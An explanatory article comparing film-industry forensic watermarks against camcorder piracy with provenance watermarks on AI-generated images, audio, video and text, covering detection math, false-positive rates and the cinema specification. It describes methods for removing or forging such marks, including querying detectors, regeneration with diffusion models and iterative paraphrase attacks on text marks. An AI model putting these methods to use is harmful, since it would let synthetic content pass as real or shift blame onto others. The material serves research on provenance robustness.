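# What the film industry's fight against camcorder piracy teaches about durable AI provenance

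## Camcorder piracy and the kinds of watermark used against it

Camcorder piracy is the recording of a film while a cinema shows it. Pirates and studios call the copy a cam. Since the early 1980s, American film studios have fought cams partly by marking their films, first with patterns of dots that laboratories printed on the film and later with digital watermarks. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound that software can read but people should not notice. A studio that finds a marked cam online can read the signal to learn which cinema the copy came from.

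Companies that run generative AI systems now use the same technique for a different purpose. They hide marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce so that people can later check where the material came from. These marks face the same problem as cinema watermarks when someone films a screen with a phone or records a loudspeaker. Studios and their suppliers have worked on that problem for about forty years, and the question is how much of what they learned applies to AI content.

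### How a cam is made

The crudest way to copy a film is to record it from a cinema seat with a camcorder or phone. *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (Byers, Cranor and colleagues, 2003) describes the results as generally bad in picture and sound, often with a skewed image because the camera did not face the screen squarely. The microphone also picks up laughter and coughing. A projectionist can make a much better copy because the booth has a clear central view and a cable from the cinema's sound equipment gives a clean stereo track. An audience member can also get clean sound by plugging into the socket that some cinemas provide for people who are hard of hearing.

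The picture and sound in a pirate copy can therefore be recorded separately, even in different cinemas. This complicates watermarking because the mark in the picture has passed through a lens, while the mark in the sound may have travelled only along a cable, and the two may identify different cinemas.

Byers and colleagues also searched file-sharing networks for 312 films that had been in the US box-office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003. They found copies of 183 and examined 285 samples, attributing 77% of the samples to insiders such as studio staff, reviewers and cinema employees. Forty-six samples had been filmed from a screen, but only 39 had sound recorded through the air, so at least seven filmed copies had a better soundtrack from another source. Filmed copies appeared on average nine days after the cinema release, compared with 123 days for copies of DVD quality, which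 explains why people bothered with them. The count probably understates crude cams, because the index the researchers used tended to drop poor copies. It may overstate insiders a little, because they attributed any good filmed picture with direct sound to a cinema employee, and a patron recording sound from the hearing socket could produce the same thing.

### Why encryption does not help

Studios encrypt films on discs and on their way to digital cinemas, so that only a device with the right key can play them. But once a device has decrypted a film, anyone can record its output, as Bloom, Cox and colleagues pointed out about players with analog outputs in *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (1999). Filming a screen with a camera is the extreme case. Engineers call this weakness the analog hole, and better encryption can't close it, because a machine can record whatever people can see or hear.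 The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, even relied on the hole in 2009, when it suggested that teachers who needed film clips should point a camera at a screen instead of breaking a DVD's encryption.

A watermark does not stop people from recording a film, but it is part of the picture or sound, so a good enough recording also captures the mark.

### A mark, its payload and its detector

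*Motion picture encoding and counterfeit tracking system and method* (Clark and Wary, 2005), a patent application, uses a film print numbered 2379 as its example. Suppose a laboratory wants every copy of that print to reveal the number. *Film Fingerprinting* (Schultz and Osawa, 2007) proposed writing such a number in binary and giving each digit its own frame. In binary, 2379 is 100101001011, so the laboratory picks twelve frames, puts a small dot in each frame that stands for a 1, and leaves the others clean. Those twelve bits are the payload, the information the mark carries, and they can distinguish 4,096 prints. The detector is whatever looks for the mark and reads the payload, here an investigator with a list of frame numbers. Marks on AI content have the same parts, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as a message, an encoder that embeds it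 and a detector.

This scheme can never show that a copy carries no mark, because an unmarked print with some dust on it also yields twelve binary digits, and every string of twelve digits is a possible print number. Reporting a mark in an unmarked item is called a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items in which a detector reports a mark. One fix is to add, say, twenty more frames whose dots must match a fixed pattern. If dust had an even chance of landing in each of those frames, an unmarked print would match about once in a million times. However, most of the marked frames would then carry no information about which print was copied.

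The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens after a detection. An investigator who misreads the watermark in one camcorder copy can check the shipping records. Bloom and colleagues were designing a watermark that would make DVD recorders refuse to record. They imagined a couple who could never watch their wedding video, and a Super Bowl broadcast that happened to trigger the detector in every recorder in the country.

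### Robustness and security

Robustness is how well a mark survives processing that is not aimed at it, such as compression, cropping or re-recording. Security is how well it resists a person who is trying to remove, read or forge it. Both definitions go back to the watermarking researcher Ton Kalker in 2001. *Application of Steganography for Anonymity through the Internet* (2012) reproduces a version in which a robust mark loses capacity smoothly as the marked content gets worse, and security means keeping unauthorised people from accessing the hidden bits. Some writers count robustness as part of security.

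A watermark can be robust and still be vulnerable to deliberate removal. For example, a faint pattern that is identical in every frame of a film is robust because the repetition makes it easy to find in a bad recording. But as Bloom and colleagues pointed out, a pirate can average many frames, which blurs away the changing pictures and leaves the constant pattern, and then subtract that pattern from the film.

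Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, found a similar imbalance in recent image marks, where one neural network embeds the mark and another reads it. Many of these systems withstand cropping and compression well but use no secret key. Anyone who has the software can embed known messages in enough pictures, record the reading network's numerical output for each, and solve linear equations for whatever part of the reader is still secret. The attacker can then forge a mark on any picture. The paper distinguishes this from altering one picture's pixels until the network misreads it, which may work only on that picture.

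A stronger watermark is more robust but not necessarily more secure, and it is easier to notice. For this reason, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, treats robustness, payload and imperceptibility as a three-way trade-off.

### Metadata and fingerprints

Metadata is information stored alongside the picture and sound, for instance in a file's header. DVDs had such a field, two bits that indicated whether a recorder was allowed to copy the video. Software could easily strip the bits, and they disappeared when the video passed through an analog connection, so the DVD industry turned to watermarks. A camera pointed at a screen records none of the metadata. The same limit applies to the signed records of origin defined by C2PA, an industry coalition on content provenance. *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, the International Telecommunication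 Union's report on a 2024 workshop, describes survival through screenshots and re-recording as the advantage of watermarks over metadata, but it presents this as a general property and reports no test of it.

A fingerprint is an identifier computed from content, without embedding anything in it, and matched against a registry. It can show which film a cam copies, but not which cinema the cam came from, because the film looks the same in all of them. Older patents use the term less consistently. The "fingerprint" in the title of Schultz and Osawa's patent, for example, is an embedded mark. Lawmakers use "watermark" inconsistently too. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 American and European laws, bills and policy documents and finds the word used sometimes for hidden marks only, sometimes for visible labels as well, and sometimes for any method of tracking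 where content came from.

### Four jobs for a mark

**The forensic mark added at playback.** As a film runs in a digital cinema, the playback equipment embeds a payload identifying the place and time, so the same file produces a different mark in each auditorium and at each showing. When a camcorder copy turns up, the studio or a firm working for it reads the mark. Whoever made the copy has a reason to remove the mark, as does any cinema employee who helped. The studio can keep the detector to itself and spend as long as it likes on a single copy.

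The studio adds the **copy-control mark** in post-production, and it is identical in every copy. Its payload can be tiny, since it has to express little more than "never copy" or "copy once". A consumer's own player or recorder reads it. *Content Protection for Audio and Video Content*, from the Digital Watermarking Alliance, a trade association of watermark suppliers, describes marks in film soundtracks that make a device stop or mute playback and perhaps show a message. Cinavia, used in Blu-ray players, is the best-known mark of this type. Pirate sellers gain by removing the mark, and so does any player owner who wants to watch a pirated disc. Those owners also have a detector at home, and Bloom and colleagues describe how an attacker can degrade a frame step by step, note when the detector stops responding, and use the results to work out the mark. The detector also had to be cheap to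 build, so for DVD drives it had to fit into about 30,000 logic gates and work without storing a whole frame.

A **session mark** is a watermark that a streaming service varies for each viewing session or subscriber. The service or a contractor reads the mark in a pirate stream to find the source account, so the holder of that account gains by removing it. The holder can get several differently marked copies more easily than a cinema pirate can, by opening several accounts, and can combine them to confuse the marks. Gesny and Giboulot describe the same arrangement for an image generator that writes a customer's number into every picture. In their scenario, the attacker writes another customer's number into a picture to shift the blame, rather than erasing the mark.

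**The provenance mark.** This mark identifies where content came from, for example that an AI system made it. The AI provider embeds it, and anyone with access to a detector can read it, including platforms and journalists. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) calls this a collaboration between provider and detector. Because the provider embeds a known statistical signal, a detector can often guarantee a limit on false positives, which software that judges a picture by its appearance cannot do. Gesny and Giboulot report that industry mostly favours adding the mark to the finished picture, which is also how a cinema server marks a frame of film. For images, this weakens the distinction that *From Forensics to Ecosystems* draws between AI marks, embedded during generation, and traditional marks, added to a finished work.

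An attacker can gain by removing a provenance mark, to pass off synthetic material as real, or by forging one. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes an attacker who puts a valid mark on an authentic photograph to discredit it, or on a harmful image to blame a provider. A cinema pirate has less use for forgery, though a forged mark could perhaps send investigators to the wrong cinema.

Studios and AI providers also have different incentives, since a studio marks its films to protect its own income, while an AI provider marks its output mainly for the benefit of other people. Fábrega and colleagues think providers may believe that marking deters customers. They cite reports that OpenAI left watermarks out of ChatGPT's text in 2024 partly because it feared a drop in use.

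### Dots on film prints

Before digital projection, a laboratory made hundreds or thousands of prints of a film, and the forensic mark was a pattern of dots in the picture. Kodak and the MPAA developed the original version, called coded anti-piracy or CAP code. According to Clark and Wary, the early laboratories had a set of slides, each with a different number shown as a small grid pattern, and projected the right one onto several frames of each print. Investigators who found a pirate copy read the print number from the pattern and asked which theatre had received that print. The code identified the print but not the showing, so investigators had to work out the showing by other means.

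Clark and Wary judged that this system had "only very limited success", mostly because of problems with recording it on camera. Film ran at 24 frames a second and ordinary American camcorders at about 30, so the projector's shutter was sometimes closed while the camera was taking a frame, and some film frames never reached the tape. Other copies lost part of the pattern because the camera did not capture the whole screen. Even an intact pattern was hard to read, and investigators often had to lay a template over it. Laboratories responded by repeating the code on two to four successive frames. Clark and Wary went further by giving each digit its own frame, with 10 to 100 feet of film between digits. They disguised the dots as dirt or scratches, made them just large enough to survive a camcorder's compression, and repeated the whole number 20 or 30 times in a feature. Because they were promoting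 a replacement, they had reason to be hard on the older system.

Independent evidence is scarce because secrecy was part of the method. In *The CAP code*, a thread on a projectionists' forum, Walsh (2000) tried to guess how the code worked. John Pytlak, a Kodak engineer, replied that he was one of its creators, that laboratories had coded hundreds of thousands of prints over 18 years, and that the code had helped to trace pirates in numerous cases. Another member proposed a blind test in which ten volunteers would each film one reel off the screen and Kodak or the studios would identify the prints. Nobody accepted on the opening page of the thread, but this proves little either way, since studios had good reason not to show pirates what they could read.

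Viewers could see the dots if they looked. Emerson, writing on the critic Roger Ebert's website, quoted one who compared the pattern to a Braille character and noticed one in about every third reel. In the 2000s the film laboratory Deluxe gave up on hiding the mark and introduced larger, reddish-brown dots that a camcorder would catch more reliably. Projectionists nicknamed them "crap code". One contributor to *When did CAP-Codes and Fake Leader Titles Start & End*, a later thread on the same forum, remembered the dots in *Master and Commander* (2003) as the worst.

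### From printed dots to AI marks

- 1981–82: Kodak's dot code comes into use. Pytlak dated the first public account of it to a *Wall Street Journal* article of July 1981.
- 1996–99: DVD players reach the shops, and film, electronics and computer companies form a working group on copy protection. Eleven companies answer its 1997 call for watermark proposals. By 1999 two rival coalitions remain.
- 2005: Digital Cinema Initiatives, a joint venture of the big studios, publishes a specification that requires forensic marks in digital cinemas. Digimarc, a watermark supplier, welcomes the requirement in an announcement carried in CreativePro's *Major Movie Studios Specify Digital Watermarking for Digital Cinema*. Kodak, the company behind the printed dots, later licenses a digital mark from Thomson for its own cinema servers, according to ScreenHub's *Kodak watermarks stolen movies*.
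- 2013: The MPAA revises its advice to cinemas on preventing recording. Cams are becoming rarer, according to TorrentFreak's *MPAA Wants Advanced Anti-Piracy Measures at Movie Theaters*, which gives some of the credit to bag searches and confiscated phones.
- 2018: Researchers publish HiDDeN, which trains an embedding network and a reading network together while simulated damage is applied between them. Most current image marks descend from this design.
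- 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon are the only companies that Fábrega and colleagues know to have deployed hidden marks by September. In October Google's report *SynthID-Image* (2025) states that its system marks all of the company's AI-generated images.
- 2026: The European Union's AI Act makes marking mandatory for providers of generative models, as Gesny and Giboulot note in September.

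## How a mark passes through a camera or microphone, and what theory says can remove it

A dot on a film print sits in one spot, so a speck of dust, a closed shutter or a badly aimed camera can destroy it. Digital marks avoid this by spreading each bit over thousands or millions of pixels or sound samples and changing each one very slightly. Engineers call this method spread spectrum, a term from radio. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) credits Ingemar Cox and colleagues with introducing it for multimedia. Many newer systems use trained neural networks instead of a hand-designed pattern, but they also have to recover a faint signal from a much stronger picture or sound.

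### Hiding a pattern and finding it again

To embed a mark, the owner first picks a secret key, which is just a long number. A program expands the key into a sequence of +1s and −1s that looks like a series of coin tosses, though anyone with the key can reproduce it exactly. Call the sequence w, and call the picture x, where each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel minus the average brightness. The program multiplies the sequence by a small number a, the embedding strength, and adds it to the picture:

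marked copy = x + a·w

On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a strength of 1 makes every pixel one step lighter or darker, which viewers are unlikely to notice. To encode a bit, the program adds the pattern if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0.

A re-recorded copy also contains noise, n, so the detector receives r = x + a·w + n. It rebuilds w from the key, multiplies each received value by the matching element of w, and adds up the products. This sum is the correlation:

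ρ = Σ rᵢwᵢ = a·N + Σ xᵢwᵢ + Σ nᵢwᵢ

Here N is the number of pixels. The mark contributes exactly a·N, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The other two sums have no preferred sign, since neither the picture nor the noise has anything to do with the key, and most of their terms cancel. What remains is typically about σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of picture and noise combined. The mark therefore stands out from the interference by a ratio of

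a·N / (σ·√N) = (a/σ)·√N

The ratio grows with the square root of the number of samples. If σ is 50 and the strength is 1, the ratio for a single pixel is 0.02, which is far too low for detection. It is 2 for 10,000 pixels and 29 for the roughly two million pixels of a high-definition frame. The detector reports a mark when the correlation passes a threshold. If the interference follows a bell curve, a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations wrongly flags about one unmarked item in a million.

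Lens blur and compression in a cam smooth away a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next, so designers have to use coarser patterns. If each element of w covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, a frame holds only 8,100 elements, and the ratio for one frame drops to about 1.8. The detector then has to add up many frames.

Most of the interference comes from the film itself. A detector that has the original can subtract it first, which *Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007) calls private detection. A blind detector, which doesn't have the original, has to treat the film as noise. If subtraction reduced σ from 50 to 10, the detector would need only one twenty-fifth as many samples. A studio has the original and can subtract it after aligning the copy with it. A platform that checks an uploaded clip for an AI mark usually has no original to subtract.

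The embedder has the original, though, and can adjust the mark to it. Tai and Mansour (2019), in *Audio Watermarking over the Air With Modulated Self-Correlation*, first remove any part of the sound that resembles the pattern, so that without noise the work no longer interferes. *Improved Spread Spectrum* (2003) reports gains of 20 decibels in some examples by preventing the work from acting as noise. Plain spread spectrum would need a hundred times as many samples for the same improvement.

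Designers tend to put the mark in the middle frequencies, because compression throws away the finest detail first and changes to the coarsest features are easy to notice. *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2016) uses a random subset of the strongest middle frequencies of an image. In audio, the mark can also become audible in quiet passages, so *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals* (Kirovski and Malvar, 2003) uses a procedure that finds such passages and decides whether to mark them.

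### What a camera does to a picture

A camera that films a screen from one side records a four-sided figure with unequal sides instead of a rectangle. Eight numbers describe this distortion, and a program can calculate them from the positions of the four corners. If the pirate cropped the corners out of the shot, the program needs other reference points.

Small errors in these numbers can weaken or destroy the correlation. A 1% error in scale shifts the picture almost ten pixels at the left and right edges of a frame 1,920 pixels wide, even if the centre matches perfectly. A pattern that changes at every pixel then gives no correlation over nearly the whole frame. With 16-pixel blocks, about 40% of the correlation survives at the edges and more survives towards the centre. Coarse patterns therefore tolerate both misalignment and blur better, but they leave fewer elements to add up.

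The mismatch in frame rates that spoiled some of the printed dots also affects digital marks, because some camera frames mix two frames of the film. If the pattern changes with every frame of film, the mixed frames contain a weakened version of each pattern. Designers can hold the same pattern over several frames, but a still scene then interferes in the same way in each frame, so the interference does not average out.

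Uneven light does less harm. Dimming a corner of the screen multiplies both picture and mark by a factor below one, so a corner at half brightness contributes half as much to the correlation. Because the factor is never negative, the contributions from different parts of the screen still add instead of cancelling.

### What a room does to sound

A microphone in a room picks up sound directly from the loudspeaker and also reflections from the walls, each with its own delay. The reflections strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Tai and Mansour, who work at Amazon, represent this by splitting a short block of sound into frequency components and multiplying each component by its own factor, gₖ. Unlike the lighting factors, these can be negative. The part of the correlation that comes from the mark becomes

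a·Σ gₖwₖ²

and if the signs of gₖ vary, the terms cancel. The correlation falls to about the level of the noise, even though much of the mark is still in the recording.

The microphone's clock also runs slightly faster or slower than the player's. Tai and Mansour calculate that an error of 100 parts per million, which is ordinary for consumer equipment, shifts a recording made at 48,000 samples a second by up to 4.8 samples every second.

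A detector could estimate the room's factors and correct for them, as radio receivers do, but this takes time and computing power. Tai and Mansour instead repeat the pattern in nearby blocks and multiply the received blocks by each other, rather than by a stored copy of the pattern. The room changes both blocks in the same way, so its factors appear as gₖ², which is never negative. But a chord held across both blocks also repeats and can look like a mark. To counter this, they flip the sign of the pattern in some blocks according to a secret sequence. When the detector undoes the flips, the mark adds up and the music largely cancels.

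They tested this by applying 12 measured room responses to marked audio. Detection was almost perfect when the mark lasted longer than 0.8 seconds, and a one-second mark tolerated clock errors of up to about 300 parts per million. Their detector shows only whether a mark is present and reads no payload. They checked for false alarms in just 41 minutes of unmarked audio, or about 490,000 starting points, which is too little to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

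### Why misalignment is worse than noise

If re-recording doubles σ, the ratio halves, and the detector can make up the loss with four times as many samples. Misalignment removes the mark's contribution, and more samples don't help. Once a random pattern shifts by one element, it matches the detector's copy no better than an unrelated picture would. A longer recording can make detection worse, because clock errors build up. A drift of 4.8 samples a second shifts the mark by 72 samples after 15 seconds and 1,440 after five minutes. Nadeau and Sharma, in *Insertion, deletion robust audio watermarking*, say that this sensitivity to misalignment has limited the success of audio marks in copy control.

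Investigators who have the original can line up the copy with it by matching distinctive points in the two pictures, calculating the distortion and reversing it. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe this kind of matching as the standard way to fit an altered or partial copy onto its source. It suits cinema well because the studio knows which film was copied and has a perfect version of it.

A blind detector can try many alignments and keep the one that gives the highest correlation, but each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. If the detector tried 1,000 positions at each of 21 scales, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million per attempt, about 2% of unmarked items would set it off. To bring the overall rate back to one in a million, the designer has to raise the threshold from 4.75 to about 6.5 standard deviations, and a mark needs a little under twice as many samples to reach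 it. The added computing time is a bigger problem than the extra samples, especially if the search also has to cover rotation, perspective and speed.

Designers can shorten the search by adding a second, easily found pattern whose position shows how the copy has shifted. Venkatesan and Jakubowski warn that such additions, and repetition in general, may also help attackers. Nadeau and Sharma use short blocks of pattern, which drift affects less. An algorithm then looks for a plausible sequence of blocks, allowing for places where the recording has lost or gained samples.

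Neural marks get their tolerance to distortion from training. StegaStamp, for example, is an image mark designed to survive printing and re-photographing. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it is trained on distorted images and includes a component that corrects small changes in perspective. Training gives no assurance about distortions the designers left out, whereas an investigator who has the original can measure whatever distortion a particular camera produced.

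### Payload against durability

Every bit needs its own share of the samples. If a designer divides N samples among k bits, the ratio for each bit is

(a/σ)·√(N/k)

Quadrupling the payload therefore halves the margin for each bit, unless the designer makes the mark stronger and risks people noticing it. Designers have chosen very different payloads.

| Mark | Payload | Bits per second | Time per bit |
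|---|---|---|---|
| Digital cinema | 35 bits in 5 minutes | 0.12 | 8.6 seconds |
| DVD-Audio copy control | 3 bits in 15 seconds | 0.2 | 5 seconds |
| WavMark, a neural mark for speech | up to 32 bits in 1 second | 32 | 0.03 seconds |

At 24 frames a second, the cinema mark can use about 206 frames for each bit. WavMark carries about 274 times as many bits per second. If both marks used the same kind of signal at the same strength, each cinema bit would stand out about 17 times as clearly as each WavMark bit. This is only a rough guide, because a neural network can use the signal more effectively than a plain pattern can. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a mean bit error rate of 0.48% for WavMark across ten kinds of processing, on clips of 10 to 20 seconds.

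The cinema rate works because films are long. A two-hour cam contains the five-minute payload 24 times, and an investigator can combine the repetitions. At the same rate, an eight-second AI-generated clip would carry less than one bit. A provider can instead use a denser but more fragile mark, or embed less information. Showing that a particular system made a clip only requires detecting the mark, and every sample can count towards that one decision. To also record which customer made the clip, the provider has to use samples to encode a customer number.

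### False alarms on a billion clips

A detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million will wrongly report about 1,000 marks if a platform runs it on a billion unmarked clips. Whether this is tolerable depends on how many marked clips there are. Suppose the detector catches 90% of marked clips. If the platform has a million of them, the detector finds 900,000, and only about one report in 900 is wrong. If it has only 1,000 marked clips, the detector finds 900, and more than half of its reports are wrong.

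Studios have an easier problem because they examine copies they already know to be pirated. At the same error rate, a studio that checked 100 unmarked cams would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm.

In theory, lowering the false-alarm rate from one in a million to one in a billion raises the threshold from 4.75 to 6 standard deviations, which requires only about 60% more samples. It is harder to confirm that the detector achieves that rate. The calculation assumes that the detector's scores on ordinary pictures and sounds follow a bell curve, and nobody can check a rate of one in a billion on a few thousand examples.

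Detectors that read a payload usually count how many bits match the expected message. Zhao and colleagues accept a 32-bit mark if at least 23 bits match, a threshold that about 1% of unmarked images would meet by chance. A billion unmarked images would therefore produce about ten million false alarms. To get the rate below one in a million, 30 of the 32 bits have to match. For the same rate, a 96-bit message needs 72 matches, so it can tolerate 24 errors, but fewer samples carry each bit.

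These figures assume that a detector reads random bits from an unmarked image. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the error-correcting detectors of TrustMark, an open image mark, falsely detected a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, and they advise verifiers to test for a specific expected message. This works if a provider puts the same message in every image. A provider that gives each of a million customers a different message, and checks an image against all of them with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match each, should expect about one false match per unmarked image.

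### What a detector gives away

A forensic investigator can keep the detector private, but outsiders must be able to detect copy-control and provenance marks. In 1998 Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz listed access to a detector among the general ways to defeat a mark. The same year, in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, Ton Kalker and colleagues asked whether someone could work out the secret by feeding inputs to a detector and observing its outputs, and how much effort this would take.

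Plain spread spectrum is particularly vulnerable to an attacker who can query the detector. If each pixel is one dimension of a space, the boundary between marked and unmarked pictures is flat, and the secret pattern is perpendicular to it. The detector's answer about a picture near the boundary therefore reveals something about the pattern's direction. The number of queries an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas the work of guessing the whole pattern blindly would double with each additional pixel.

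Keeping the method secret does not prevent this. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe their entry in a contest that gave researchers three marked images, online access to a detector and three months to defeat an unknown mark. They defeated it in the first phase with the highest average picture quality among the attacked images. They then turned their approach into general methods for working out a marking algorithm from a detector's answers.

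Venkatesan and Jakubowski proposed a detector that calculates the correlation on many random subsets of the data and uses the median. An attacker who changes a few values affects only a minority of the subsets, so the median hardly moves and the detector's answers reveal little. In their tests on ten images, ten correctly guessed elements of the pattern were enough to fool a detector that used the average, but the median stayed close to zero. With 32 correct guesses the median reached the edge of a false detection, and the attack fully succeeded with 64 to 128. Trying every combination of 32 signs takes about 4.3 billion queries, or more than 13 years if the detector waits a tenth of a second before each answer.

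This defence assumes the attacker has to guess a whole group of elements at once. Venkatesan and Jakubowski themselves describe the true security of spread spectrum as uncertain. They also make the key depend on the image, so an attacker who learns the pattern in one picture can't simply remove it from others. A company that runs its detector as an online service can limit queries per user and watch for unusually many inputs close to the threshold. It can do neither once the detector is in a home player or in software anyone can download.

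### Removal by regeneration

An attacker with a generative model may not need the detector. Zhao and colleagues study an attack that adds random noise to a marked image, or to a compressed representation of it, then uses a model to reconstruct a clean picture. The noise overwhelms the mark, and the model fills in plausible detail. The attacker does not know the key or the marking method.

They prove a limit on every possible detector. Let Δ be the overall size of the change that the mark made to the picture, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Let L be the factor by which the compressed representation shrinks or stretches that change, and let σ now be the strength of the attacker's noise. After the attack, detecting the mark is at least as hard as looking at a single number and deciding whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred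 on

L·Δ/σ

where both curves have a standard deviation of 1. For a spread-spectrum mark Δ is a·√N, so without compression this is the same ratio as before, (a/σ)·√N. The only difference is that the picture no longer counts as interference. The limit therefore applies even to a detector that has the original film.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the limit with L = 1 and noise 1.16 times Δ, which gives a ratio of 0.86. At that ratio, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% must miss at least 93% of marked images, and one with a rate of one in a million must miss at least 99.995%.

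The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the noise applies to every value separately while Δ adds up the mark's changes across the whole picture. Take a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels with a faint mark that changes each value by about 1% of its range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Δ is almost 9, and noise of 1.16Δ on each value would be about ten times the range. No model could recover the picture from that. The theorem is useful only if the compressed representation discards most of the mark first, so that L is small. For neural representations, nobody knows L in advance, and calculating it takes both the marked and the unmarked image. Zhao and colleagues found that existing marks shrank substantially, but they acknowledge that a designer could make a mark that resists this. They also prove that the regenerated picture stays close to the original, provided the model could have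 restored the unmarked picture from the same amount of noise.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Zhao and colleagues attacked four marks on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images. Regeneration removed three of the marks more than 99% of the time. StegaStamp, the mark built for cameras, survived until they used a diffusion model (which builds pictures by removing noise) with a large amount of noise. It did best partly because it was the strongest mark, meaning it changed the images most. On the photographs, its changes were about 3.5 times as large as those of the next strongest, DwtDctSvd.

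A mark may be harder to remove from video than from a still image. If the same mark runs through 100 frames and the attacker adds separate noise to each, the ratio rises tenfold, from 0.86 to 8.6, and the limit no longer rules out reliable detection. Existing detectors might still fail, and the attacker could add more noise or use a model that reconstructs many frames together.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the removal of marks that change the content of a picture, because their Δ is not small. Tree-Ring, for example, alters the random starting point from which a diffusion model builds an image, so the marked image has a somewhat different composition. Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring resisted their attack. An AI provider can use such a mark because nobody expects a particular composition, but a studio can't change the composition of a finished film for each cinema.

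*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a 2025 survey, describes a later attack called CtrlRegen, which rebuilds the image from fresh random noise instead of a noisy version of the marked picture. The starting point then contains no trace of the mark. But the attacker still wants the same picture, so some information has to come from the marked copy, and a mark in the composition could come with it. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues, who tested watermarks only against routine processing such as compression and cropping, still cited the result of Zhao and colleagues as a limit on what any benchmark can claim. They did not claim that the marks they tested would survive a determined attacker.

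### An attacker who needs only something as good

Regeneration tries to preserve the picture. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, consider an attacker with a looser goal, who wants any unmarked output that answers the same prompt equally well. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay, for instance, does not need a paraphrase of the marked essay and will accept a different one that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues call a mark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. They prove that strong marks are impossible under two assumptions:

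- The attacker can judge whether one output is as good as another.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can reach any part of the range of good outputs.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality holds up, and repeats. The provider can mark only a small fraction of all possible good outputs without causing false alarms. After enough changes, the attacker's output no longer depends on the secret key, so the detector flags it about as rarely as it flags unmarked material. A detector with few false alarms is therefore especially easy to evade this way. The proof holds even if the detector is private and has access to the original prompt.

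The theorem does not establish how long this takes. The number of steps depends on how quickly the random changes spread over the range of good outputs, and nobody has a general figure for real images or video. The second assumption can fail when a prompt has only one acceptable answer, but then the provider has no room to embed a mark either.

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested the attack on text, where it defeated all three marks they tried. A weak language model suggested the changes and other models checked the quality. The quality check was essential, because in 40 comparisons GPT-4 always preferred the marked text to what the weak model wrote alone. They also ran 100 successful steps on images with two kinds of mark, redrawing a small random square each time. The average p-value, which is the chance that an unmarked image would score as high, rose from 0.000006 to 0.059 for one mark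 and from 0.00002 to 0.206 for the other, with a slight loss in quality. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary, since the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the one that made the pictures. They also used a very lenient threshold for detection, counting a mark as gone only once the average p-value passed 0.05. Under a one-in-a-million threshold, neither mark's average would have counted as a detection even before the attack.

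The theorem matters much less for cinema, because people who download a pirated film want that film and not another of equal quality. A pirate can alter only details that the audience will not miss, so the studio's mark is far better protected than in the case the theorem covers. A propagandist who needs convincing footage of a riot can accept any version, which is the situation Zhang and colleagues describe. Someone who wants to pass off one particular AI-generated video as real, perhaps because millions of people have already seen it, is in a position closer to the pirate's.

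Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak marks, which resist only a specified set of changes. Such marks can trace an exact copy, keep AI output out of training data and make cheating less convenient. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest combining marks with fingerprints, which can match a copy to a registry even after someone has removed the mark. This could help against regeneration, where the picture stays recognisably the same. It helps less against a long series of changes that ends in a different picture, and it works only if the provider has registered the original.

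## What the studios' digital cinema specification requires of a mark

In the early 2000s Boeing ran a business that delivered films to cinemas digitally, and it hoped to deter theft with forensic marks. It reviewed the leading products in development and concluded that none met both the fidelity and the security needs of high-definition digital cinema. Its verdict carries some weight because it was a prospective user, though it may also have wanted a reason to develop its own mark. Boeing wanted a mark that was invisible and robust, worked alongside its compression and encryption, and took very different amounts of effort to insert and to detect. That difference makes sense if a cinema has to insert the mark while the film runs and an investigator can take days to read it.

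Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI), the studios' joint venture, turned similar wishes into written rules in July 2005. Bilgin and Marcellin's *JPEG2000 for Digital Cinema* describes the payload in the first edition, and version 1.3 of DCI's *Digital Cinema System Specification* (2018) kept it.

### Thirty-five bits every five minutes

The specification requires a payload of at least 35 bits. Sixteen of them encode the time in 15-minute steps. A leap year has 35,136 such steps, which fit within the 65,536 values that 16 bits allow. The time stamp omits the year, so it repeats annually, but this hardly matters for a newly released film. The other 19 bits encode the location and allow about 524,000 values.

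The location recorded in the mark is a number that identifies a machine. Each auditorium has a media block, a sealed computer that decrypts and plays the film, and its manufacturer builds in a number that nobody can change without breaking into the unit. The manufacturer keeps a database that links this number to the block's serial number, and distributors keep their own lists of where each block is installed. An investigator needs both the database and the lists to trace the 19-bit number to a cinema. According to *The Trust Model*, part of Cinepedia's online guide to cinema technology, a film might not play if the distributor's list is out of date, so cinemas have a reason to report their equipment correctly.

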